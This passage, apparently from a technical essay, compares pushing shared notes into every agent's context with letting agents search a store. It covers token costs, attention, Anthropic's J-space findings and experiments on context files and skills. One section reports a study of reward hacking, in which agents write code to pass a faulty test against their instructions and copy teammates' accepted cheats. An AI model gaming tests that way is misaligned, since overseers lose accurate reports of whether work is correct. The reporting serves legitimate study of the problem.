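tokens after 50 steps. (This counts each agent's own posts, which are in its context anyway.) If the software selects one post per step and sends only that one to everybody, each context grows by 300 tokens per step, or 15,000 in all.

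A search that returns five records of 200 tokens each adds 1,000 tokens. An agent that searches at every step and keeps all the results adds 50,000 tokens in 50 steps. That is a third of what pushing everything adds, but more than three times what pushing one selected post adds. Search adds few tokens mainly when agents use it occasionally, or when the software replaces old results with new ones.

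The difference grows when one counts reading as well as storage. A language model receives its whole context at each step, so a post from the first step comes round again at all the later ones. If the context gains $g$ tokens per step, the total the agent receives from this source over $T$ steps is

$$g + 2g + \dots + Tg = \frac{g\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

For $T = 50$ this is $1{,}275g$. The table includes a combined design that keeps five selected posts in every context, replaces old posts as new ones are selected, and adds the latest search results. All the figures are illustrative and exclude the agents' own work.

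| Design | In each context after 50 steps | Received by each agent over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Push every post from ten agents | 150,000 tokens | 3,825,000 tokens |
| Push one selected post per step and keep them all | 15,000 | 382,500 |
| Search at every step and keep all the results | 50,000 | 1,275,000 |
| Search at every step and keep only the latest results | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Five selected posts, plus the latest search results | 2,500 | 125,000 |

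The number of tokens push adds also rises quickly as a team grows. Unselected posts add $n^2pT$ tokens across the team, so doubling the number of agents quadruples the total. With one selected post per step, doubling the number of agents only doubles the tokens delivered. Selection uses tokens too, because something has to read the ten candidates, but it reads each one only once. Over 50 steps, a selector reads 150,000 tokens of new posts and the ten agents together receive another 150,000, compared with 1.5 million if the software sends everything to everyone.

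The saving depends on how well the selector chooses posts. If it picked one of ten at random at each step, the server note would have about a 59% chance ($0.9^5$) of still waiting after five steps. With a poor selector, urgent news can therefore reach an agent later than it would through a lucky search. Urgent posts may need reserved places, as perceptions have in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design, or permission to exceed the limit of one post per step.

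### A small pushed state and a large searched store

A team should combine push and search when its accumulated records are too large to push into every context and some of its news affects agents whose own work would not lead them to search for it. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* recommends a similar division, borrowed from computer hardware, between a small, fast cache for immediate reasoning and a larger, slower memory for lasting records and retrieval. Such a cache may belong to a single agent, however, so a team would need to share it and push changes to every agent for it to work as a broadcast.

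For a particular note, a developer can compare the cost of pushing it with the waste it is likely to prevent. Let $p_i$ be the chance that agent $i$ needs the note, $q_i$ the chance that it would find the note by searching if it did need it, and $L$ the number of tokens it would waste without it. If the note has $s$ tokens and stays in $m$ contexts for $D$ steps, pushing it is worthwhile when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i (1 - q_i) L > m s D$$

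Suppose the server note is 40 tokens long and would stay in the other four agents' contexts for 20 steps. Pushing it uses $4 \times 40 \times 20 = 3{,}200$ tokens. Suppose also that each of the four has a 50% chance of needing the note and a 10% chance of finding it by search, and that an agent that needs the note but doesn't find it wastes 20,000 tokens on a mistaken rewrite. Pushing the note then saves an expected $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 20{,}000 = 36{,}000$ tokens, far more than it uses, so the note belongs in the pushed state.

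Keeping a 300-token explanation of leap years in four contexts for 50 steps would use 60,000 tokens. Only the date-parser agent needs it, and if that agent has a 90% chance of finding it by search, posting it to every context would save only 2,000 tokens on average, so the explanation belongs in the searched store.

A long note can go in both the pushed state and the store. The pushed state might contain a one-line version of the server note and the name of a longer record in the store. The date-parser agent would then have enough information to leave the parser alone, and an agent trying to repair the server could open the record for the error messages. As in He and Wu's model, the broadcast would give agents a reason to search for something they would not otherwise have looked for.

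The pushed line also needs an expiry rule. Once the server is working again, an old record in the store can mislead only the agents that retrieve it, but an old line in every context can lead the whole team to ignore failed tests that may now be caused by real bugs. The software could recheck the server every few minutes and remove the line once the server responds. If no program can check the news, the agent that posted it could confirm it at set intervals, and the software could move unconfirmed lines to the searched store.

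Small teams may not need both parts. Five agents that post a few short notes an hour could push every note into every context and add selection when the contexts begin to fill. Search alone is enough for an archive of past repairs if agents consult it only with specific questions, because they already have a reason to ask.

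## Whether text in the context has been broadcast inside the model

A note pinned in all five contexts has reached all five agents, if each agent counts as one receiver. But the date-parser agent's context also contains its instructions, the code it is editing and the output of its tests. When the tests fail, its language model has to pick the server note out of all this text, which looks a lot like a search.

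### Attention as a lookup

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text in a series of layers. For each position in the text, which holds one token, the model keeps a list of numbers that the layers update in turn. Information moves between positions through an operation called attention:

1. From each position's numbers, the model computes a query, a key and a value, using three sets of weights that it learned in training.
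2. It compares the current position's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, and scores how well each one matches.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It mixes the values in proportion to these weights and uses the result to update the current position's numbers.

If $q_t$ is the query at position $t$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at position $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query, the weights and the resulting mixture are

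$$w_{tj} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{mixture}_t = \sum_{j \le t} w_{tj}\, v_j$$

The query depends on what the model is processing. At the line of output where a date test fails, one query might match the server note, while another matches only the nearby code. The model has many chances to find the note because each attention head in each layer does its own lookup. A model with 60 layers of 64 heads does 3,840 lookups for every token.

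A longer context makes each lookup harder, other things being equal. Suppose the server note is 40 tokens long and every other position gets the same score. In a context of 2,000 tokens, the note's tokens must each score about 3.9 higher than the rest to receive half the weight, since $\ln(1{,}960/40) \approx 3.9$. In a context of 64,000 tokens, they must score about 7.4 higher. Training can teach a model to produce such gaps, so this arithmetic doesn't predict how often a real model will miss a note.

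### Push and pull one level down

A sceptic could conclude that nothing is ever really pushed. Putting the server note in a context only moves it from one searchable collection to another, and attention searches the new collection much as a vector store would, by multiplying a query by stored vectors. A query from date-handling code may match the note poorly in either collection. Examining smaller parts wouldn't reveal a real push either, because any receiver, even a specialist process in a brain, must be in a suitable state to pick up what reaches it. On this view, whether something counts as pushed depends only on the level of detail at which the system is described.

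The other answer is that the distinction is real but holds only for a chosen level, just as the count of receivers depends on the system boundary. For the team, the question is what has to happen before the note can affect the date-parser agent. While the note is in a database, no attention head can find it until the agent or its software runs a search. Once it is in the context, the model compares it with every later token, and nobody has to decide to look. Ordinary attention also has no cut-off. A note that matches poorly gets a small weight, whereas a vector store that returns five records gives the sixth no influence at all. (Some newer models use sparse attention, which skips many earlier positions, so the contrast is weaker for them.)

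The second answer is more useful for classifying a store because it identifies something the developer can change. The first is a fair reason not to assume that a model has used text just because the text was delivered to it.

Information also moves through a transformer without any lookup. At a single position, each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every later layer receives the whole list. The table shows all three kinds of transfer.

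| Level | Receivers | How the server note's content reaches them | Push or pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team | Five agents | Software places the note in each context | Push |
| One model, between positions | Later positions in the same context | Their queries match the note's keys | Pull, repeated automatically |
| One model, between layers | Later layers at the same position | An earlier layer adds the content to the residual stream | Push |

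### A small workspace in Claude

The residual stream carries far more information than a workspace should. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a small part of the stream does much of what a workspace does. The France and China swaps described earlier come from this paper. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model.

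They started from reportability, since people can usually put a conscious thought into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the model's internal state at one layer affects the words it may produce, either immediately or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, it averages this effect over positions and a thousand sample texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

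Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's state at the same or a later position. Averaging removes effects specific to one text and leaves a general tendency to produce certain words. The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction in the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the states that are combinations of a few of these directions. An investigator can read the J-space's contents as a list of words.

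These words often appear in neither the input nor the output. When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, similar swaps produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

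Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the state. They used another method to find the model's representation of each hidden step, then split each representation into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

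They then removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. Claude still wrote fluently, and it answered multiple-choice questions and extracted answers from passages about as well as before. When they removed the directions across the widest range of layers, multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and summarising and translation fell below the level of a smaller Claude model. Performance in mathematics fell much less when Claude could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

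An agent asked whether the test server is up could probably extract the answer from the server note in its context without the J-space. Inferring from that answer that a failed date test is no evidence of a bug takes a further step, and that is the kind of task that suffered. A developer who checks delivery by questioning the agents could again get a misleadingly good result.

### A note can be in the context and outside the J-space

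The J-space is small, accounting for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activity. About 25 word directions are typically active at once, and many of these overlap in meaning. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. The model held related words together much more easily because it represented their shared category. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the J-space within a few words.

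The server note may therefore enter the J-space when the model reads it and be gone from there a few lines into the date-handling code. The model keeps the keys and values it computed for the note, so a later query can bring the content back. Gurnee and colleagues compare this arrangement to the brain's silent working memory, but it is closer to cued recall in that only a matching query brings the content back. The note is active and broadcast at the level of the team, even while it is latent inside the model between lookups.

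Not everything in a text enters the J-space when Claude reads it. In one experiment, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the question before the passage asked for the next word, Claude supplied an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-space. When the question asked for the part of speech, "adjective" appeared in the J-space at three positions in the passage. Claude used the information in both cases, but it entered the J-space only when the question asked for it.

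Models that process images behave similarly. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, found that the question changes which concepts, such as an object's identity or colour, are accessible as a model prepares its answer. During training, concepts became readable early, but models learned to select among them reliably only later. A model that can represent a server failure therefore may not select that fact when a test fails.

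Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space contents between positions. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of heads in the relevant layers that did this best and switched them off. In a test where they had planted a concept in Claude's internal state and asked what it detected, correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads in the same layers caused no similar drop. So attention inside the model combines pull and broadcast. A query starts the transfer, but what arrives at the new position can then be available to many later processes.

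### How closely it matches the theory

Dehaene and Naccache, proponents of the neural version of the theory, see close parallels. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, which Anthropic invited, lists reportability, limited capacity, wide connections and the use of one representation for many tasks. They also recognise the split between deliberate reasoning, which needs the J-space, and routine processing, which mostly doesn't. They were impressed that training produced this organisation without anyone designing it.

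Dehaene and Naccache had doubts about ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of a content into the workspace, and their first draft asked for a direct test. Gurnee and colleagues then gave Claude blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the internal state followed the proportions fairly smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the network it settled on one country or the other. This looks like ignition, although brains also show ignition in conditions other than ambiguous input. It is less clear whether contents compete with each other. Holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic made Claude's performance only moderately worse, and Dehaene and Naccache say it is still uncertain whether Claude's limits resemble human ones.

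The lack of autonomous recurrence is a larger difference. The brain's workspace sustains itself through loops that can run without new input. A standard transformer passes information through its layers once for each token, then stops unless it produces or receives another. Dehaene and Naccache allow that successive layers may do some of what loops do in a brain, and that a model rereading its own output forms a slower loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examined models that reuse the same layers and found a workspace in them too, although the two designs differed in how its contents could be accessed. Built-in repetition therefore seems compatible with a J-space but not necessary for one.

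Claude can attend to all the earlier tokens in its context at once, however far back they are, while human working memory loses most of its contents within seconds. But Claude has no lasting episodic memory, because a conversation doesn't change the connections in its network. If the date-parser agent starts a new session, the note isn't in its context unless the software supplies it again, so the inner workspace can't replace the team's long-term store.

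One test the two neuroscientists proposed is especially relevant to delayed use. Claude had to complete sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that "violin" at the start always meant "river" at the end, with a varying number of distracting words between them. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired completion across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. An agent that reads about the server long before its tests fail has to connect the two across a much longer gap.

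### Working memory or workspace

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Izak Tait argues that the J-space is a working memory, not a workspace. A standard transformer has no parallel units that compete to submit information, and it can't broadcast a winner within one pass because later layers never send anything back to earlier ones. Tait thinks the lens simply shows information that stays stable while successive layers use it.

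Both sides agree on much of this. Gurnee and colleagues report finding no clearly separate input processors and no broadcast through recurrent loops, and they claim only part of the theory's architecture. The six markers used earlier also count against a full workspace, since bare language models rated Absent on persistence and on goal-directed selection. But "working memory" leaves out one of the main findings, that a single small representation feeds many different operations while most of the model's activity does not. "Workspace-like" is a reasonable description if it refers to this function rather than a complete copy of the brain's architecture.

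The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* argues that "broadcast" may mean little more than "reportable", because the lens selects for reportability and later layers can be expected to use what it finds. The essay also cites an early outside analysis of open models that did not show the sharp division into input, workspace and output layers reported for Sonnet 4.5, so the exact borders of the J-space are uncertain. The spider result is harder to dismiss, since the model neither read nor wrote the word "spider", yet changing it inside the model changed the answer. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

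Whether the J-space is called a workspace or a working memory makes little difference for the date-parser agent, because text can be in the agent's context without being in the J-space either way. Anthropic adds that the experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences, and that question stays open under either label.

### Where the note is, and what surrounds it

Some text in the context is more likely to influence the output than other text, even though all of it is available to attention. Researchers have known since 2023 that models often use information in the middle of a long context less well than information at the beginning or end. Newer models have improved, but unevenly.

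*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on school mathematics problems placed either at the end or in the middle of contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, with 50 problems in each condition. When the surrounding text consisted of other problems with worked solutions, one older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, fell from 96% correct at the end to 8% in the middle of the longest context. Three of the four newer models stayed within 6 percentage points of their accuracy at the end, and the fourth lost 32 points.

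When the surrounding problems had no solutions, however, all four newer models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Encyclopedia and news text did much less harm as filler, and three of the five older models stayed within 4 points at every length. Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Text that resembles what the model needs seems to cause most of the trouble, and a context full of teammates' open requests and failure reports would contain plenty of it.

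We can't use these results to estimate how likely an agent is to miss the server note, because Zhang and colleagues moved the task itself. An agent's task may well be clear, with only the relevant fact buried. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reanalyses older data that fit the team's case better, since the researchers moved the passage containing the answer. When that passage came first, accuracy barely changed between 10 and 30 documents, but it did change when they moved the passage. The data come from one model and fairly short contexts, so we can't be sure the same holds in longer ones.

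Models don't always do worst in the middle of a long context. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-context test, found the usual weakness there when models had to supply missing words or paragraphs, but most did best there when supplying a missing sentence, apparently because they relied on superficial overlaps between sentences. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the weakness is built into deep transformers before training begins. If so, the newer models' results suggest that training or design can offset much of it for some kinds of text.

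Deleting the middle of the context to save space would be a mistake because, as *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out, information that is hard to use may still be in use. Repeating the note is safer. With 8,000 tokens of context, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine of Zhang and colleagues' models within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem was placed at the end. At 64,000 tokens, it did so for only two of the four models tested, and Zhang and colleagues present the second copy as a diagnostic, not a cure. For the repair team, the software could repeat the note directly after the output of a failed test, where little other text would separate it from the agent's decision.

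### Ten contexts and one message

Suppose a larger team has ten agents, and the software posts the server note in every agent's context. The note still may not enter any agent's inner workspace when it matters. Each model might process the note correctly, move on to its own code and never form a query that retrieves it. This would look the same in a log as a successful broadcast.

A developer using an open-weight model could run Anthropic's published code and check whether "server" appears in the J-space when the agent interprets a failed test. The result would be only suggestive. In the experiment with a Spanish passage, "Spanish" was present in the J-space during all four kinds of task but affected the answers in only two. The lens can also miss ideas that have no single-token name. Planting a note and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes is still the better test of whether the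 agent uses the note, and the lens can help explain why a note had no effect.

Even if the note entered all ten inner workspaces, it isn't obvious that the team would have one workspace. One argument that it would starts from Gurnee and colleagues' suggestion that a model may compute with its workspace partly by writing text and reading it back. If written text can join the successive states of one model into a single process, perhaps it can also join the states of ten models.

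But much less passes between agents. Within one context, attention can retrieve the internal states that the model computed at earlier positions, whereas another agent receives only the words. Each of the ten models computes its own keys and values for the note, which depend on what comes before it in that context. One agent may connect the note with its failed tests, while another connects it with a deployment it has to postpone. This variety is useful, and a broadcast is meant to allow it, but nothing makes the ten models settle on the same content. "Server" could dominate in one model while "parser" dominates in another, and neither would displace the other.

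Dehaene and Naccache wonder whether a partitioned model could host two J-spaces that occasionally disagree, like the two hemispheres of a split-brain patient. Ten agents with separate contexts are already partitioned in this way. To work as one workspace, the team would need a process outside the models that compares what they produce, selects from it and returns the result to all of them. The ten inner workspaces would then receive the team's broadcast. A message that all ten had taken in would still be ten separate uptakes until that process had selected something from their replies.

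## What experiments show about push and pull

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives a team of agents the same records and changes only how the records reach them. The closest evidence comes from studies of single coding agents, which compare instructions that are always in the context with instructions the agent has to open. Studies of teams mostly vary something else, such as what the agents post or which stores they can read.

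### The same information, always loaded or fetched

Coding agents commonly get standing instructions in two ways. A file named AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's agent, goes into the context of every session. A skill is a file the agent opens on demand. Its name and a short description are always in the context, and the agent uses them to decide whether to read the rest, so a skill combines a small push with a pull.

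Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports the largest advantage for always-loaded text. Vercel, which develops the web framework Next.js, tested an agent on Next.js features too new to be in the model's training data. A skill containing the documentation didn't help at all, and in 56% of cases the agent never opened it. When Vercel added an instruction to explore the project and then use the skill, the agent opened it more than 95% of the time and passed more tests. The agent passed all the tests when Vercel replaced the skill with an entry in AGENTS.md.

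However, the entry contained only an index of the documentation files and an instruction to prefer them to what the model remembered from training, so the agent still had to open the files. Vercel therefore compared two ways of getting an agent to fetch documentation, and the better one pushed a detailed list of the available files. The wording of the instructions also mattered. On one task, an agent missed a change to a configuration file when told that it must use the skill first, but made the change when told to explore first. Vercel does not name the model or give the number of tasks, although its percentages would fit a set of 19.

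In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) compared no instructions, an always-loaded AGENTS.md, and a folder of files that a line in the prompt told the agent to consult. The tasks came from real changes to three Python projects. Over 288 runs with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the delivery method made no detectable difference to how many tasks the agents solved. Khatri examined the near misses and found that the agents had failed at the programming itself, and that a fact from the file would not have been enough in any of them.

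The folder held the same text as AGENTS.md for only one of the three projects, a compiler called opshin. For the other two, it held roughly 10 and 18 times as much. Opshin's file also contains a warning, similar to the server note, that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the warning, 2.44 times with the warning always loaded, and 1.67 times when it had to open the file. These averages come from very few tasks, and Codex took about as long with the warning as without it. Still, pull did no worse than push here, probably because the prompt had told the agent where to look, whereas the date-parser agent had no such prompt.

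*Skill Blocks* (Nakasuji, 2026) came closer to isolating the loading rule. It compared putting a whole skill in the context with letting the model request parts of the same skill by one of three methods. Across five sets of tasks, mostly with a model reported as GPT-5.5, the main comparisons found no difference in quality but large differences in token use. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, a tool that loaded sections on request cut the input by 62.5%, counting each cached token as a tenth of a token. The prompts differed because each method needed its own instructions, and Nakasuji warns that the tests can't show that the methods are equally good.

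| Comparison | No extra information | Always in the context | Opened on demand | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | 53% | 100%, with an index only | 53%, or 79% with an instruction to use the skill | The text and the instructions |
| Khatri, Claude Code | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% | The text, for two of three projects |
| Khatri, Codex | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% | The text, for two of three projects |
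| Nakasuji, ScienceWorld | Not tested | 68% | 74%, 69% and 60% for the three methods | The instructions for loading |

In all of these comparisons, most of what the agent could fetch was about its task. An agent writing Next.js code has an obvious reason to open a file about Next.js. Where on-demand loading did as well as push, the result therefore applies to notes an agent would look for anyway, such as the leap-year rule for the date-parser agent.

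Loading a file into every context doesn't make it useful. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared always-loaded files with no file on 438 tasks, using four combinations of agent and model. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and files written by a language model lowered it slightly. Costs rose by about a fifth. The agents clearly used what they had read, since they ran a packaging tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise.

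### How often agents fail to fetch

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured missed retrievals directly. They took 82 tasks with known relevant skills and added irrelevant skills to the library. Three open-weight models opened 73.6% of the relevant skills when no irrelevant ones were added, but 27.4% when 1,000 were added. In about half of the runs with 1,000 added, the models opened no skills at all.

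When Liu and colleagues asked the models only to choose skills from the same crowded library, without doing the task, the models still picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. The trouble arose when they had to choose while working, and it came more from the meaning of the irrelevant entries than from their length. On ten of the tasks, replacing those entries with blank placeholders of similar length raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%.

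When a team pushes an index and leaves the records in a store, a long list of plausible titles can discourage agents from opening any records. Pushing a one-line version of the server note avoids part of this problem because the agent has nothing to open.

These failures may not show up in success rates. The share of relevant skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81.3% to 30.9% on a smaller set of tasks, while the share of tasks it could solve within three attempts fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%. In *mimeo* (2026), agents opened a profile of an expert's methods in only 5 of 16 runs, yet their answers scored about the same for coverage as when the profile was always in the context (0.979 against 0.957). Both results are weak evidence about cases where an agent needs information that it can't work out for itself.

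Whether an agent reads stored material depends heavily on the model. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 opened skills in all 40 of its audits, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened none with the same software and skills. A store that works with one model may therefore go unread when a developer switches to another.

Agents are also less likely to open every skill they need when a job requires several. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that if a job needs four skills and an agent opens each with an independent probability of 0.6, it will open all four only about 13% of the time. They have designed a 20,400-trial study to measure how reliably agents open a relevant skill when the same situation recurs.

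These figures probably overstate how often an agent would find the server note, because the tests use skills that fit the task.

Some evidence comes from assistants that must offer help before anyone asks. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reports that with Claude Haiku 4.5, three retrieval-based memories, including one designed to anticipate the situations in which a record would be needed, did worse than no memory on the ProactiveBench test. The paper instead proposes keeping a list of pending intentions and raising each one when conditions call for it. This system scored best with all three models in the main comparison. It changes both what the memory records and how that information reaches the assistant, so the change in delivery may explain only part of the improvement.

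### Teams whose members each have part of the evidence

Psychologists have studied a version of the repair team's problem since 1985. In a hidden-profile task, everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each member also has a fact that nobody else knows. Only the combined facts point to the right answer. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that human groups spent much more of their discussion on facts they all knew than on facts only one member knew. It also found that they were much less likely to find the answer than groups whose members had all the facts.

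Tests by Li and colleagues showed a similar gap in groups of language models. In one example, four agents choose whether to evacuate to a hill, a town reached by a tunnel or a city reached by a bridge. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails up the hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The other two have the facts that rule out the tunnel. The hill is the right choice, but an agent with only its own facts can't see why.

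To find out where groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made each agent state everything it knew in its first message. On 18 tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could evidently combine the facts once an agent had stated them. Adding an agent that summarised each round of discussion raised accuracy only to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini, since a summary can't include facts that no agent has mentioned.

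The experiment didn't vary delivery, so it isn't strong evidence for push. The intervention changed what the agents posted in a group discussion, where each post presumably reaches the other agents without a search. Posting comes before delivery, and a failure there affects a pinned block and a vector store alike. If the login agent assumes that everyone has noticed the broken server, or doesn't think it worth mentioning, neither store will contain a note about it.

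Telling agents to share more helped only partly. In a trial on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups told to share all their information reached 46.7% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for single agents that had all the facts. A short procedure worked better. In each of two rounds, every agent had to contribute one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks as before, accuracy reached 80.0% for GPT-4.1 and 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The repair team could adopt a similar rule requiring each agent to post anything that would change how the others should interpret their own results.

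Larger groups generally gained less from discussion. The gain fell unevenly from about 35 percentage points with three agents to less than one with seven, although the tasks also differed between group sizes. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may share information more readily.

An agent that lacks a fact can also ask for it, as the main agent does in Salemi and colleagues' system. If no helper can answer, the main agent rewords its request several times before giving up. The system's advantage over direct assignment may come from letting more helpers see each request or from letting helpers judge what is relevant, since the design changes both. Requests wouldn't help with the server note, because the date-parser agent doesn't detect that it is missing information.

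The board that Han and Zhang tested can't settle the matter either, because every agent that acted had all of it in its prompt.

### Shared, private and mixed memories

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) varied who could read a memory. Its system, LLMA-Mem, is for teams of agents that work through a long series of tasks. The system records past tasks, turns repeated successes into general procedures, and tracks which agents are good at what. In the local version, each agent has a private memory, and in the shared version, all agents use one. The hybrid version keeps past tasks private but shares the procedures and the statistics about the team.

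Wu and colleagues compared the three on 100 coding tasks with one model, Qwen3-32B. The score combines the quality of the work with the quality of communication, averaged over the series.

| Memory | Combined score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.0 |
| Local | 49.4 |
| Shared | 48.6 |
| Hybrid | 46.9 |

Agents did best with private memories, and did worse with the hybrid than with no memory. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents with different roles, such as writing code and checking it, retrieved lessons suited to another role. That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small and come from one model on one kind of work. Liao and colleagues' household agents, by contrast, did better with a global memory than with local ones, but they all did similar jobs and shared only general lessons.

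The comparison provides no evidence about push, because in every version the software ranks records by similarity to the current task and by importance, then gives the agent the top few. Shared memory widens the set of records an agent might receive, but the server note would still have to match a query about dates to reach the agent. The scores also measure what teams learn from one task to the next, so they can't show whether news reaches agents in time during a task.

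### When the wrong thing spreads

Making information reach more agents also spreads bad examples. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. An agent could honestly fail that test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer for that test, which its instructions forbade. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played.

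In the team experiments, agents could see their teammates' submissions from the previous round, usually labeled accepted or rejected. When those submissions included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when all the submissions were honest. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models Vaid tested and in two small open models. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

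The record was a file in each agent's working folder that the agent had to open, so it counts as pull here. A store can spread a bad habit without pushing its contents if agents routinely read it before they submit work. The two small open models had no tools and received the task's files in their prompts, presumably including the record, but comparing them with the other models would mix the effect of delivery with many other differences. Vaid varied the record's contents and its label for the cheat, but did not compare different kinds of memory store.

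Labels had a large effect. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 68% with an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Marking a bad record as wrong may therefore be less safe than removing it, although Vaid leaves removal for future work.

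Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap could reflect problems that tempted several neighbours independently, but the share of cheaters also rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Vaid did not test what would happen if every agent saw every submission, but the network's layout suggests that the planted cheat could then have reached all of them in one round.

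Experiments with warnings hint that delivery matters. When an honest agent left a warning in the record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without it. A warning in the team chat cut the number from 54 to 18 of 84. But the record in the chat experiment had no labels and no statement of how acceptance worked, and agents may have had to open the chat too. Vaid later tested warnings in both places in one experiment, and the record's label again made a large difference. After a chat warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labeled the cheat as accepted, and 20% if it had no label.

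At least for cheating, the influence persisted much less through written notes than through a continuing context. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

### The missing experiment

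A direct test would run the same team on the same job many times and change only the rule that moves records into the agents' contexts. The agents' own posts would vary from run to run, so a script should write the same notes at the same times in every run. Every agent should have the same search tool and instructions about it, and each run should start from the same saved state.

The notes should include two planted ones: the server note, which the date-parser agent has no reason to search for, and the leap-year rule, which it would look for without help. The tester would then compare five conditions for each planted note:

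| Condition | What happens to the planted note |
|---|---|
| Absent | The script leaves it out |
| Search on request | It goes into the store, and an agent can search for it |
| Automatic search | Before each step, the software inserts the five notes closest to the agent's task |
| Push | Before each step, the software inserts the five newest notes in every context |
| Positive control | The software puts it in the context just before the decision it should affect |

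Automatic search and push give the cleanest comparison because both insert five notes without any action by the agent. If the notes are of equal length, the agent's context is also equally long in both conditions. The absent condition and the positive control serve the same purposes as in the planted-item test.

Let $P$ be the share of runs in which the date-parser agent makes the right decision. The quantity of interest is how much more push helps with the note nobody would look for:

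$$D = (P_{\text{push}} - P_{\text{search}})_{\text{server}} - (P_{\text{push}} - P_{\text{search}})_{\text{leap year}}$$

As an invented example, suppose that push gives 90% and automatic search 10% for the server note, and that push gives 95% and automatic search 90% for the leap-year rule. Then $D$ is 80 − 5 = 75 percentage points. $D$ should be large and positive if the argument for broadcast is right, and near zero if the store retrieves well enough to replace a broadcast.

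A third planted note should be false, such as a claim that the server is down when it works. If push makes more agents ignore real bugs, the comparison should count that harm.

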